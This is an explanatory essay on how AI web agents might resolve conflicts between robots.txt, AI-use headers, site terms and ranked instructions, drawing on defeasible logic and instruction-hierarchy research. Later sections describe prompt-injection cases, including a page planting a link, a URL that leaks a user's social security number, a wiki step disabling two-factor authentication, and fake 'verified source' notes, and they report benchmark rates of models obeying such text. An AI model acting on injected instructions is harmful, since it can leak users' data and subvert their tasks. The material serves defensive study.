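Martin Thomson, a co-author of both AI Preferences drafts, answered happypants's question about such a case on 27 February 2026. He gave the draft's default order, "n > y > ?", under which any `n` takes precedence.

John Mueller of Google objected on 2 March in the thread happypants had started. He worried that robots.txt would automatically override signals attached to individual pages, and he wanted the draft to rank signals by how specific they are as well as by their value. A robots.txt rule for `/foo` also covers `/foo/bar`, `/foo?bar=buzz` and `/foobarbuzz`, while a header on `/foo` covers only that page. Tyler Martin, founder of a content-licensing company, agreed and compared the idea to CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, in which broad rules set defaults and narrower rules override them.

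Thomson replied the next day, in the thread's last message, that the vocabulary treats all sources as equal by default, but the specification for one method of attaching preferences may give that method precedence over others. Precedence was therefore "permitted, but not baked in". He wrote that building it in would make the vocabulary more complex, and he was not sure that enough sites would need it. The August and September versions of the two drafts still don't rank the header against robots.txt.

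The two positions give different results in only one situation, which is the one at news.example:

| robots.txt | Header | If `n` wins | If the more specific signal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y` | `y` | allow | allow |
| `y` | `n` | disallow | disallow |
| `n` | `n` | disallow | disallow |
| `n` | `y` | disallow | allow |

Mueller's best argument is that under Thomson's default, a header can add a restriction but never lift one. If a site's robots.txt contains `ai-use=n`, a header with `ai-use=y` has no effect. People don't usually write rules that have no effect, so whoever added the header probably wanted an exception. Mueller's order would also help writers who can set preferences for their own pages but can't edit the site's robots.txt.

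The best argument for Thomson's default is that it may be unclear who wrote each statement. If a publisher's lawyer chose the `n` and a plug-in added the `y`, the narrower signal is the one chosen with less thought. A mistake in favour of use can also be harder to reverse, since a company can't easily remove an article from a model it has already trained. Specificity also won't rank every pair of signals. Illyes and Thomson expect preferences to appear in file metadata and registries as well, and a header, a metadata tag and a registry entry can all refer to the same image.

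Mueller later suggested giving each attachment mechanism a fixed specificity. This seems to be the weakest part of his proposal, because a mechanism is a poor guide to how narrow a decision was. One line of server configuration can add the same header to every page on a site. Conversely, a robots.txt rule can apply to a single address if it ends in a dollar sign, which marks the end of the path. Since Content-Usage lines use the same path matching, the publisher of news.example could probably write:

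```
Content-Usage: /reviews/phone$ ai-use=y
```

With fixed rankings, a header that someone had applied to the whole site would defeat a robots.txt line about one page.

The comparison with CSS also gives Mueller only limited support. According to MDN's *Specificity*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, browsers compare the specificity of rules only within one origin and layer. The origin is roughly the party that supplied the rules, which can be the browser, its user, or the website. Browsers decide which origin prevails before they compare specificity. CSS is therefore a good precedent for letting a publisher's narrow rule override the same publisher's broad one, but not for letting one party's narrow rule override another party's.

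### How robots.txt chooses between rules

Within robots.txt, specificity has long decided conflicts. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of RFC 9309, require a crawler to use the most specific match, which they define as the one with the most octets. An octet is a byte, and in an ordinary path each character takes one. For the address `/reviews/phone`, the count is:

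```
Disallow: /            1 octet
Allow: /reviews/       9 octets     → allow
```

When two plain paths like these match the start of the same address, the longer one is more specific. It must begin with the shorter path, so every page under the longer path is also under the shorter one. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should allow access.

The protocol handles rules for named crawlers differently. A crawler with a group under its own name follows that group and ignores the general one. In an example from Koster and colleagues, the general group blocks everything under `/example/`. Two crawlers, barbot and bazbot, have a group that blocks only `/example/page.html`, so they may fetch the rest of the directory. Another crawler, quxbot, has a group with no rules and may fetch the whole site. An administrator who adds a group to impose one extra restriction on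 a crawler can therefore accidentally free it from all the general restrictions.

Content-Usage lines follow the longest-path rule too, but break ties the other way:

```
Allow: /reviews/
Disallow: /reviews/                      → allow

Content-Usage: /reviews/ ai-use=y
Content-Usage: /reviews/ ai-use=n        → disallow
```

Illyes and Thomson point out this difference in their draft. Their example closes a site to AI training but opens the directory `/ai-ok/`, which would be impossible if `n` always took precedence. So the draft already lets specific rules prevail inside robots.txt, and Thomson's disagreement with Mueller is about statements in different places. It makes sense to treat these cases differently, because whoever edits robots.txt can see the general rule and the exception together, whereas the person who sets a page's header may never have seen robots.txt.

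The proposed agent-permissions.json format lets a page's own file override the one at the root of the site. Marro and colleagues intend the root file as a default and the page's file as a set of custom rules. If the page's file replaces the root file completely, a page file that only permits one button, for example, would also drop the root file's ban on direct messages. A named group in robots.txt carries the same risk. It would be safer for the page's file to change only the rules it mentions.

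### Rules that other rules can defeat

Counting characters works for paths, but not for terms of service or licences. For those, an agent needs a general way to record that one rule overrides another. Defeasible logic provides one, with rules that hold unless a stronger or more specific rule defeats them.

A theory in this logic contains facts, rules and a superiority relation. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes three kinds of rule:

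- The conclusion of a strict rule follows without exception. For example, giving a page to a language model counts as AI use.
- The conclusion of a defeasible rule normally follows, but other rules can defeat it. For example, pages on news.example are closed to AI use.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one. If a hosting company's template supplied `ai-use=n`, that is a reason to doubt that the publisher objects. It is not a reason to think the publisher agrees.

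In symbols, with `O` for obligation, these are:

```
strict        give_to_model → ai_use
defeasible    on_site ⇒O ¬ai_use
defeater      template_default ⇝O ai_use
```

Neufeld illustrates the need for strict rules with traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A person immediately sees that the permission is an exception to the ban. Software needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and another that defines safety, perhaps by treating any movement within a metre of another object as unsafe. Web agents need such rules too. Nobody can confidently write the corresponding rule for the phone review until the working group decides whether fetching a page that a user names counts as AI use.

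The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as `r2 > r1`, meaning that rule r2 is stronger than rule r1. The logic takes this list as given. In one example from Governatori and Mullins, a norm forbids campers to light any fire in a forest, while another requires park rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. The second norm is narrower, but the outcome still depends on the priorities of the two norms. Reasons to add a pair to the list include a rule's specificity, the authority behind it, and its date.

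### When a conclusion follows

Guido Governatori, Francesco Olivieri and colleagues adapt the logic to obligations and permissions in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. Unless the facts already settle the matter, a program can prove that an act is permitted if:

1. at least one permissive rule for the act applies, meaning that all its conditions hold; and
2. every applicable rule that prohibits the act is weaker than some applicable rule in its favour.

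It can prove that the act is prohibited if:

1. at least one rule that prohibits the act applies; and
2. every applicable rule in the act's favour, including permissive rules and defeaters, is weaker than some applicable rule against it.

If the program can show that one of these conditions fails, it marks the conclusion as refuted. This means only that the conclusion can't be proved from the theory, so refuting a prohibition does not prove that the action is permitted.

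The rule that supports a conclusion need not defeat every opposing rule by itself. Suppose the company in the phone case has written consent to use news.example by automated means. With `P` for permission, the rules about fetching the review are:

```
r1    on_site ⇒O ¬fetch              Disallow: /
r2    automated ⇒O ¬fetch            terms of service
r3    in_reviews ⇒P fetch            Allow: /reviews/
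r4    written_consent ⇒P fetch       subscription agreement

r3 > r1      the longer path prevails
r4 > r2      the terms make an exception for consent
```

The Allow line defeats the blanket Disallow, and the consent defeats the terms. Neither permission defeats both prohibitions alone, but together they do, so the agent may fetch the review. Without the consent, r4 does not apply and nothing defeats the terms, so the permission no longer follows. A prohibition doesn't follow either, because no priority pair ranks the terms above the Allow line.

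Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove that conflicting rules can't produce contradictory conclusions as long as the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, a single conflict makes every statement derivable.

### Explicit permissions as exceptions

Permissions need their own kind of rule, as an example in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* shows. A law bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. A programmer who has only rules for obligations might represent the sign as an obligation to make a U-turn. If that rule overrides the ban, the program concludes that drivers must make a U-turn.

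A permissive rule avoids this. The same paper represents an Australian law that forbids people to engage in credit activities, such as lending, without a licence:

```
r1    ⇒O ¬credit_activity
r2    licence ⇒P credit_activity
r2 > r1
```

The first rule has no conditions, so the ban applies to everyone by default. Rule r2 is stronger but applies only to people who hold a licence, so the program derives a permission for them and the ban stands for everyone else.

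A defeater could also lift the ban. In its basic form it would only leave lending unprohibited, whereas r2 produces an explicit permission that can satisfy a condition in another rule. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues show that if the logic lets defeaters produce permissions too, they behave almost identically to permissive rules. The distinction is still useful for a web agent, which can use a permissive rule for a statement such as `ai-use=y` and a defeater for evidence that an `n` got into a file by mistake.

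Governatori and Mullins use a camping law to explain how a ban can remain in force despite an exception. One norm forbids camping on public streets at any time, and another permits it on Tuesdays. If a ban on all camping logically entailed a ban on Tuesday camping, the two norms would contradict each other. Governatori and Mullins instead treat the inference from the general ban to a particular day as defeasible, so the Tuesday permission blocks it for that day and the ban still covers the other six. On this view, news.example's clause against "automated means" covers the phone review by default, but an explicit permission from the publisher for that review could exempt it.

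Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues also let a rule include what someone must do after breaking it. A customer might have to pay an invoice within seven days, failing that pay 5% interest, and failing that pay 10%. An agent that finds a prohibition only after it has fetched a page could use a similar rule:

```
automated ⇒O ¬fetch ⊗ delete_copy
```

The symbol ⊗ introduces the fallback. An agent that fetches the page and then deletes its copy complies with this rule, though less fully than one that never fetched the page. If the programmer writes the two duties as separate rules, the same agent complies with the second but still breaches the first. The single rule is accurate only if the publisher accepts deletion as making up for the fetch, and nothing in the terms at news.example suggests that it does.

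### The cost of computing the answer

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove that a program can compute every conclusion of a theory in time that grows linearly with the theory's size, which they measure as the number of rules plus the number of times statements occur in them.

Their algorithm repeatedly simplifies the theory. After determining whether an act is permitted or prohibited, it removes that statement from the conditions of the remaining rules and deletes any rules that can no longer apply. Each removal leaves less for later steps to do, so the total work can't exceed a fixed multiple of the theory's original size. This is a tighter bound than the rough estimate, which multiplies the number of statements by the number of rules.

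An agent that reads half a dozen signals will have perhaps a dozen rules, so speed is not an obstacle. The harder tasks are translating a contract into rules and finding out whether a condition such as written consent holds, and the complexity result covers neither.

Neufeld tested the logic by training a program to play a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but broke a norm. A theorem prover checked the program's moves against the norms, and the program received a penalty for each violation. It learned to leave the ghosts alone with two different training methods. The norms required the player to be "benevolent" without mentioning ghosts directly, so the prover also needed rules about what counted as benevolence. The facts were easy to obtain because software can read every ghost's position from the game, but no such source exists for who holds the copyright in a review.

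### The phone review with and without a ranking

Suppose again that `ai-use` covers pages a user names by URL. The theory for giving the phone review to a language model then has two facts and two rules:

```
facts    on_site          the review is on news.example
         has_header       the review arrived with ai-use=y

r1       on_site ⇒O ¬ai_use          robots.txt
r2       has_header ⇒P ai_use        header
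```

If the header is an exception to the general rule, the superiority relation contains `r2 > r1`, and the permission follows:

```
1.  r2 applies                          has_header is a fact
2.  r1 applies                          on_site is a fact
3.  r1 is the only rule against ai_use
4.  r2 defeats r1                       r2 > r1
5.  ai_use is permitted                 from 1, 3 and 4
6.  no prohibition follows              r2 applies, and r1 does not defeat it
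```

Without that pair, the first three lines stay the same but neither conclusion follows:

```
4.  nothing defeats r1                  the superiority relation is empty
5.  no permission follows               from 2 and 4
6.  nothing defeats r2                  the superiority relation is empty
7.  no prohibition follows              from 1 and 6
```

In the second result, no prohibition follows, so Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues would count AI use of the phone review as weakly permitted, even though the publisher's robots.txt contains `ai-use=n`. An agent that acted on every such weak permission would allow use whenever a conflict was unresolved. It should record a conflict rather than the absence of a stated preference, and fall back on the AI Preferences default, which is disallow.

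Whether to include `r2 > r1` depends on what the publisher meant. If the agent has already fetched other reviews, it can check their headers for evidence. If only the phone review carries `ai-use=y`, the header is probably a deliberate exception. If every review carries it, someone has probably configured the whole section or site that way, and the header is not evidence of a decision about this review.

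Even if a header appears only once, an agent can't assume that it overrides robots.txt. Longest match works within robots.txt because administrators and crawlers both know the rule. No published rule puts headers above robots.txt, and a publisher who had read the draft would expect `n` to prevail. Keller and Thomson allow other ways of resolving conflicts, so an operator could let the more specific signal prevail without departing from the draft, but it would then be choosing the rule that suits its own task. Until the working group adopts a ranking, following the draft's default is safer unless the publisher has indicated that the header is an exception.

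### The higher, the more specific and the later rule

Lawyers have long used three maxims to rank conflicting rules:

- *Lex superior*: the rule from the higher authority prevails. A constitution defeats a statute, and a statute defeats a local bylaw.
- *Lex specialis*: the more specific rule prevails over the more general one.
- *Lex posterior*: the later rule prevails over the earlier one.

A higher authority's rule prevails over a subordinate's so that subordinates stay within the powers they have received. A narrow rule prevails over a general one because whoever wrote it presumably had the case in mind, and because the general rule would otherwise make it pointless. A later rule prevails over an earlier one so that lawmakers can change their minds without having to find and repeal every old rule.

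The second and third maxims conflicted in Morton v. Mancari, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1974. A 1934 statute gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the agency that administers federal policy on tribes. In 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in most federal jobs. The later statute seemed to end the preference, but the earlier one was more specific. The first maxim didn't settle the conflict because Congress had passed both statutes. The Court upheld the preference, reasoning that a general statute does not displace a specific one, whichever came first, unless Congress clearly intended it to.

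The three maxims can each select a different rule. Suppose that in January the board of the company that owns news.example bans AI use of all its content. In March the reviews editor puts `ai-use=y` on the phone review, and in October an administrator adds `ai-use=n` to robots.txt for the whole site. The board has the highest authority, the editor's rule is the most specific, and the administrator's is the latest.

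An agent can't simply add a pair to the superiority relation each time one of the maxims applies. The board's ban would defeat the editor's permission because the board has more authority, but the permission would also defeat the ban because the permission is narrower. The relation would then be circular, and consistency would no longer be guaranteed. Under the proof conditions above, each rule would defeat the only rule against it, so the program would derive that AI use is both permitted and prohibited.

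The maxims therefore need their own ranking. Lawyers usually put authority first, and Morton v. Mancari puts specificity ahead of date unless the lawmaker clearly intended otherwise. Under that ranking, the board's ban prevails over the header unless the board let its editors make exceptions. An outside agent would rarely know about the ban, so it would usually see only the header and the robots.txt line. It would then follow the header as the more specific rule, even though the publisher's highest authority had refused permission.

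Dates do little to resolve conflicts between rules on the web. A file's modification date shows when someone last saved it, perhaps to correct an unrelated line. A server creates a new header for every response, so the header's date doesn't show when anyone chose the setting. The problem rarely arises within one file, because the new version replaces the old.

### When neither rule is narrower

One rule is more specific than another only if the second covers every case the first covers, and other cases too. Many pairs of rules overlap without meeting this condition.

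Koster and colleagues include such a pair in an example file:

```
Disallow: *.gif$            6 octets
Allow: /publications/      14 octets
```

The first rule covers GIF images anywhere on the site, and the second covers everything in one directory. An image at `/publications/cover.gif` falls under both, and neither rule is an exception to the other. The directory rule takes precedence because it is longer, so a crawler may fetch the image. If the administrator renamed the directory `/pub/`, its rule would have only 5 octets and the crawler could not fetch the image, even though nobody's wishes about images had changed.

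The method is arbitrary in this case but still useful, because every crawler that applies it correctly gets the same answer, and an administrator who dislikes the answer can lengthen a rule. An agent that has to compare a header with a contract lacks even that convention.

Signals can also be narrow in different respects. Suppose news.example added a robots.txt group that named the company's agent and contained `ai-use=n`, while the phone review kept its header. The group would be narrower about who may act, and the header would be narrower about which page. To count as more specific overall, a rule must be at least as narrow as its rival in every respect and narrower in at least one:

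| | Pages | Agents | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-use=n` for all agents | whole site | all | AI use |
| `ai-use=n` for the company's agent | whole site | one | AI use |
| `ai-use=y` in the header | one review | all | AI use |

The header is more specific than the first of these rules but not the second. As signals add conditions about purpose, payment or dates, they can differ in more ways, so specificity will settle fewer conflicts. When neither rule is more specific, the agent should leave the pair out of its superiority relation and use a default or ask someone, rather than favor the rule with more conditions.

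A site owner may also intend a general rule to have no exceptions. For example, Cedar's general ban on showing private photos to other people is meant to override a user's permission for a particular photo, in case the user gave it by mistake. CSS lets a stylesheet's author mark a rule as important, and browsers consider that mark before they compare specificity. The AI Preferences vocabulary has no equivalent mark. A future version could add one, since the format allows extra parameters after a value. But Keller and Thomson require software to ignore parameters it doesn't recognise, so an older agent would treat the rule as an ordinary preference.

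### A specific permission from the wrong person

In the phone case, only the publisher can release the company from the terms. The user's instruction to ignore them is more specific than anything the publisher has written, because it concerns one page and one task, and it is also the latest statement the agent has received. An agent that ranked statements by specificity or date alone would therefore wrongly let the instruction override the terms.

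The agent can avoid this mistake by making authority a condition of the permissive rule:

```
r5    user_waives_terms, user_has_power_to_waive ⇒P fetch
```

The user gave the instruction but has no power to waive the terms, so r5's second condition fails and the rule does not apply. The agent therefore does not need to compare r5's specificity with that of any other rule.

This condition also protects the agent from permissions that strangers plant. For example, a reader could comment under the phone review that AI agents may copy the whole article. The comment would be on the page, about the page and newer than the terms, but the reader has no right to license the article, just as the user has no right to waive the contract. Without the condition, someone could also override the publisher's rules for a page by inserting a link to their own agent-permissions.json file.

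The same condition would be a mistake in rules that represent prohibitions. In this logic, a rule applies only if all its factual conditions are among the known facts. An agent that can't confirm someone's authority therefore doesn't rely on their consent, which is cautious. But if prohibitions had the same condition, the agent could disregard almost every robots.txt file, since these files rarely identify who chose a rule or whether that person had the right to.

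An agent should accept a prohibition provisionally and add a defeater if it finds good evidence that its author lacked authority. The crawler rule that kept archives away from public-domain material at the Library of Congress would be a candidate for a defeater, since it was not the library's policy. A defeater ranked above the rule would stop it from producing a prohibition, but the agent would still have no explicit permission from the library.

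The same test of authority applies to the header on the phone review. If the use requires the reviewer's consent, an `ai-use=y` that the publisher chose alone isn't enough, however specific it is.

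## Ranking the sources of instructions

The company in the phone case can't waive the publisher's terms, but it can decide whose instructions its own agent follows. To do this, it needs a priority ordering, a ranking that determines which source prevails in a conflict. Companies that train language models publish such rankings. But a ranking can leave a conflict unresolved, and the rules of a website the agent visits don't fit well anywhere in it.

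### One ranking, three answers

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) discusses a puzzle about a corporal with three superiors. A captain orders him to turn the heat on in winter. A major orders him to keep the window shut in winter. A colonel, who outranks them both, orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on. The corporal can't obey all three, and he can't tell from their ranks whose order to break.

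An agent could easily face the same problem. Suppose the company in the phone case pays for an online archive of old reviews, and three people there give the agent orders:

```
rank 3    director    if you use the archive, identify yourself
rank 2    manager     on this task, do not identify yourself
rank 1    user        on this task, use the archive
```

Suppose an agent receives three orders, and the one from the director has the most authority. The agent can obey any two of the orders but not all three. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for applying ranked orders, and each leads the agent to break a different order.

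At each step, Greedy applies the highest-ranked order whose condition already holds, unless that order contradicts an earlier result. At the start, the agent knows only that it has the task. The director's order doesn't apply yet, because nothing so far requires the agent to use the archive. Greedy therefore applies the manager's order first and the user's second. The director's order now applies, but it contradicts the manager's, so Greedy skips it. As a result, the agent uses the archive anonymously, which breaks the director's order.

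Reduction starts by guessing the outcome. It collects every order whose condition would hold if the guess were right, removes the conditions, and runs Greedy on what remains. It keeps the guess only if Greedy returns the same outcome:

```
guess      use the archive, identify yourself
orders     identify yourself (3), do not identify yourself (2), use the archive (1)
Greedy     identify yourself, use the archive        matches the guess

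guess      use the archive, do not identify yourself
orders     the same three
Greedy     identify yourself, use the archive        does not match
```

The agent uses the archive under its own name and breaks the manager's order.

Optimization chooses which orders to keep before it applies any of them. Starting with the highest-ranked order, it keeps the director's and then the manager's, because the agent can obey both by leaving the archive alone. The agent couldn't obey all three orders, so Optimization drops the user's. Greedy then runs on the two remaining orders and returns only "do not identify yourself". The archive doesn't appear in that result, but the agent has to stay out of it to obey both orders.

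| Procedure | What the agent does | Whose order it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | uses the archive anonymously | the director's |
| Reduction | uses the archive and identifies itself | the manager's |
| Optimization | stays out of the archive | the user's |

The ranks record which order is stronger, like the superiority relation in defeasible logic, but they don't determine how strong an order is when it depends on another. The agent has a reason to identify itself only because the user sent it to the archive and the director has a rule for people who go there. Liao and colleagues show that Greedy gives this chain of orders the strength of its weakest link, the user's order, so the manager's order defeats it. Reduction gives the chain the strength of its last link, the director's order, which defeats the manager's.

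Greedy is hard to defend here, since the agent could have foreseen that entering the archive would trigger the director's order. Optimization is usually the better choice for an agent that hasn't acted yet, because following a user's instruction shouldn't force the agent to disobey someone more senior. Reduction would be right if the director knew about the manager's rule and meant the archive to be an exception.

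All three procedures give the same result once the agent is in the archive. Its presence there is then a fact, so the director's order applies from the start and the agent must identify itself. An agent therefore needs to work out which rules an action would trigger before taking it.

### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a language model to prioritize instructions by their source. System messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above the output of tools such as a web browser. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this ranking covers two common attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to override the system's safety instructions. In a prompt injection, text in a tool's output is meant to override the user's instructions.

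OpenAI has since built a longer ranking into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 has five levels of authority, with a sixth category for text that has none:

| Level | Where it comes from | Example in the phone case |
|---|---|---|
| Root | fixed rules in the Model Spec | respect creators' rights |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | comply with applicable law |
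| Developer | the customer who builds on the model, roughly the operator | "Follow robots.txt" |
| User | the person who gives the task | summarise the review and ignore the terms |
| Guideline | defaults that context can override | the usual style of a summary |
| No authority | tool results, quoted text, attached files, the model's own messages | robots.txt, the header, the licence, the terms |

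To decide what to follow, the model gathers every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing.

Read literally, this method would not settle the archive puzzle. If the three orders came from three different levels, the user's order would conflict with the other two combined, but not with either alone. But under the Spec, the model should also discard instructions that conflict with the intent behind a higher-level one. That favours Optimization, since the director and the manager would presumably both prefer that the agent stay out of the archive.

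In the phone case, the operator's instruction "Follow robots.txt" outranks anything the user wants, but the user asked the agent to ignore only the terms, so both instructions remain in force. The user also ranks above the terms, but that rank gives the user authority over the agent but not the publisher.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026 that organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on that value contains an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using context, such as memories and earlier conversations, to understand what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new guidance also covers context from tools.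 Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a looser ranking. Claude acts on instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, and usually trusts them in that order, but users have some protections that an operator can't remove. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not in this group. Under the constitution, Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, and take their presence into account when it decides how to serve the people it works for. Claude should also consider the interests of people it doesn't work for, which gives a publisher's wishes some weight even if nobody has told Claude to respect them.

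### Why a website's rules don't fit

Neither company lets a model treat instructions in tool results as commands, because anyone can put text on a web page. In one example in the October 2025 Spec, a page contains an instruction for language models to include a particular link in their answers, and the model should leave the link out. In another, a page about tax credits recommends that visitors check whether they qualify by opening a URL that contains their social security number and income. A model that opened it would send the user's details to a stranger.

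The clause against automated access at news.example reaches the model in the same way as those requests, and it's also an outsider's attempt to change what the agent does. A model that has learned to disregard outsiders' instructions may disregard the clause too.

Anyone with authority can delegate some of it to a tool result. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instruction files in a user's project even if the user doesn't mention them. The operator's instruction to "Follow robots.txt" is a clearer case, because the operator has named the file. The file's access rules therefore carry the operator's authority, and the user can't override them. Nobody has delegated authority to the header, the licence or the terms.

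Delegation also has limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that switches off two-factor authentication. The model should check with the user before making any changes. Similarly, an operator who wrote "Follow robots.txt" would not expect an agent to obey a comment in the file telling it to email the site's administrator.

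The way researchers test models may make the problem worse. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measures how well models follow the instruction hierarchy. In some of its scenarios, a tool result contains text telling the model to refuse the user's task or skip a required step, and the model fails if it complies. This scoring is correct for an attack, and the benchmark stipulates that the tool has no authority. But training a model to ignore every such instruction could raise its score while teaching it to ignore publishers, so a high score is not evidence that the model can recognise a prohibition it should respect.

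An agent needs to let a website prohibit some actions without letting it require any, and giving websites their own rank would not achieve this. If a site ranked below the user, the user could override its prohibitions, and if it ranked above the user, text on a page could make the agent do things the user never asked for.

### Site text as evidence

One proposal is to treat a site's text as evidence of what a third party permits. The text can then restrict what the agent does, but it can't widen the agent's powers. Suppose the agent works with these sets of actions:

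```
G    actions that the operator and the user have authorised
R    actions that the site's text prohibits
S    actions that are the site's to control

actions left to the agent  =  G − (R ∩ S)
```

The agent starts with G and removes whatever the site both prohibits and has the right to control. Nothing on the page can add to G. For example, a request on the page to forward the user's emails has no effect because forwarding emails was not part of the task.

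At news.example, G includes fetching the phone review, and the terms put automated fetching in R. Fetching uses the publisher's server, so it is also in S. The agent therefore can't fetch the review unless it finds evidence of written consent. Telling the user about the clause isn't in S, since the publisher has no authority over what an agent reports to the person it works for.

A site's permissions can lift its own restrictions, but they can't give the agent a task that nobody assigned. For example, `Disallow: /` puts the whole site in R, and `Allow: /reviews/` takes the reviews out.

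This approach is compatible with the October 2025 Spec, which gives tool results no authority but tells the model to treat them as information. A CC BY-NC licence on a page is therefore information that the reviewer has reserved commercial rights, which matters because of the root rule about creators' rights. OpenAI also asks the model to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting an instruction.

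The Spec also warns the model not to let lower-level text influence how it interprets higher-level rules, so the agent has to separate the facts in that text from its arguments. The terms are good evidence that the publisher objects to automated access. If they also said that any AI system reading the page was committing a crime, the agent should give that claim little weight, because a publisher doesn't decide what the law means.

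The proposal's main weakness is that evidence has no effect unless a rule gives it weight. Suppose the operator had written nothing about site rules and the user said to ignore them. An agent that followed only the ranking would note the publisher's objection and fetch the review anyway. The Spec's rules on law and creators' rights would prevent some of this, but a ban on automated access is often contractual, and neither rule clearly covers that. The operator or the model developer would have to add a default such as "respect a site's restrictions on its own server and content", at a level that users can't override.

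### How a hostile site could abuse it

A site that can only restrict an agent can still cause trouble, most obviously by prohibiting things it has no right to control. A shop might ban agents from comparing its prices with a competitor's or from leaving without buying something. The set S exists to exclude such rules. Its boundary will sometimes be unclear, because a shop could argue that its prices are its content and that it may decide who repeats them. An agent should at least be free to tell its user what something costs.

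A site can also steer an agent by prohibiting the alternatives. For example, a hotel might prohibit agents from selecting refundable rates. The hotel controls its own booking system, so the prohibition falls within S, and the user asked the agent to book a room. An agent that took the cheapest remaining option would buy a non-refundable room that the user may not have wanted. The formula guarantees that every remaining action is authorised, but not that the agent's choice among them still serves the user. If a prohibition removes the options a user would probably prefer, the agent should stop and report it.

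Text on a page may not come from the site owner. On a marketplace, a seller could write in a product description that agents must not read reviews with fewer than three stars. McCauley and colleagues plant their test instructions in places such as product descriptions, support tickets and a code project's README file. An agent can give more weight to robots.txt and HTTP headers, which outsiders usually can't edit, than to text in the body of a page.

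Models also give too much weight to labels that assert authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of the eight models tested, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. A hostile page could use such a label to present a false permission, such as a notice that the agent's company has already consented to a charge. The agent should check claims like this with the company.

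Most of these abuses do less damage than obeying a malicious command. An agent that wrongly accepts a prohibition usually fails at a task the user can do by hand, while one that wrongly obeys a command may send away private data, which can't be undone. Wrongly accepting a prohibition does more harm when people need an agent because a site is uncooperative. A researcher checking a housing site for discrimination couldn't do the work with an agent that honoured every ban on automated access, which is one reason to let operators change the default.

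### Whether models keep to a ranking

All of this assumes that a model gives its sources the priority it should. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. In one group of scenarios, the user asked for something that the system message prohibited. In the other, a tool result contained an instruction that interfered with the user's task. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the higher-ranked source prevailed, after weighting to keep large categories from dominating:

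| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium effort) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT 5.2 (medium effort) | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
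| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

An operator's choice of model matters a great deal. How well a model resists instructions from users is a poor guide to how well it resists instructions in web pages, and Grok 4.20 is one example. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised the average for tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5%.

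Models complied 89.5% of the time on average when the system message prohibited one particular tool, but only 53.2% of the time when it prohibited all tools. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a sentence in the system prompt to keep an agent off the web.

Conflicts with more than two ranks are harder. Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, the model solves a short Python problem while following 12 style instructions, some of which contradict each other, for example by requiring two spaces, four spaces or a tab for indentation. Each instruction has a numbered tag, and the one with the lower number takes priority. The other half adds ranked conflicts to instructions taken from 46 real agents.

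Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, Qwen3.5-397B 34.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%, Kimi K2.5 32.7%, Grok 4.20 31.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, passed 4.1%.

These scores understate how often models follow each instruction, because one mistake fails the whole task. A coding task has about six winning instructions, so a model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of tasks. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score of at least about 80% is attainable, and part of the difficulty comes from the ranks. When they kept the number of winning instructions fixed and raised the number of ranks from 6 to 12, which also added conflicts, accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 percentage points.

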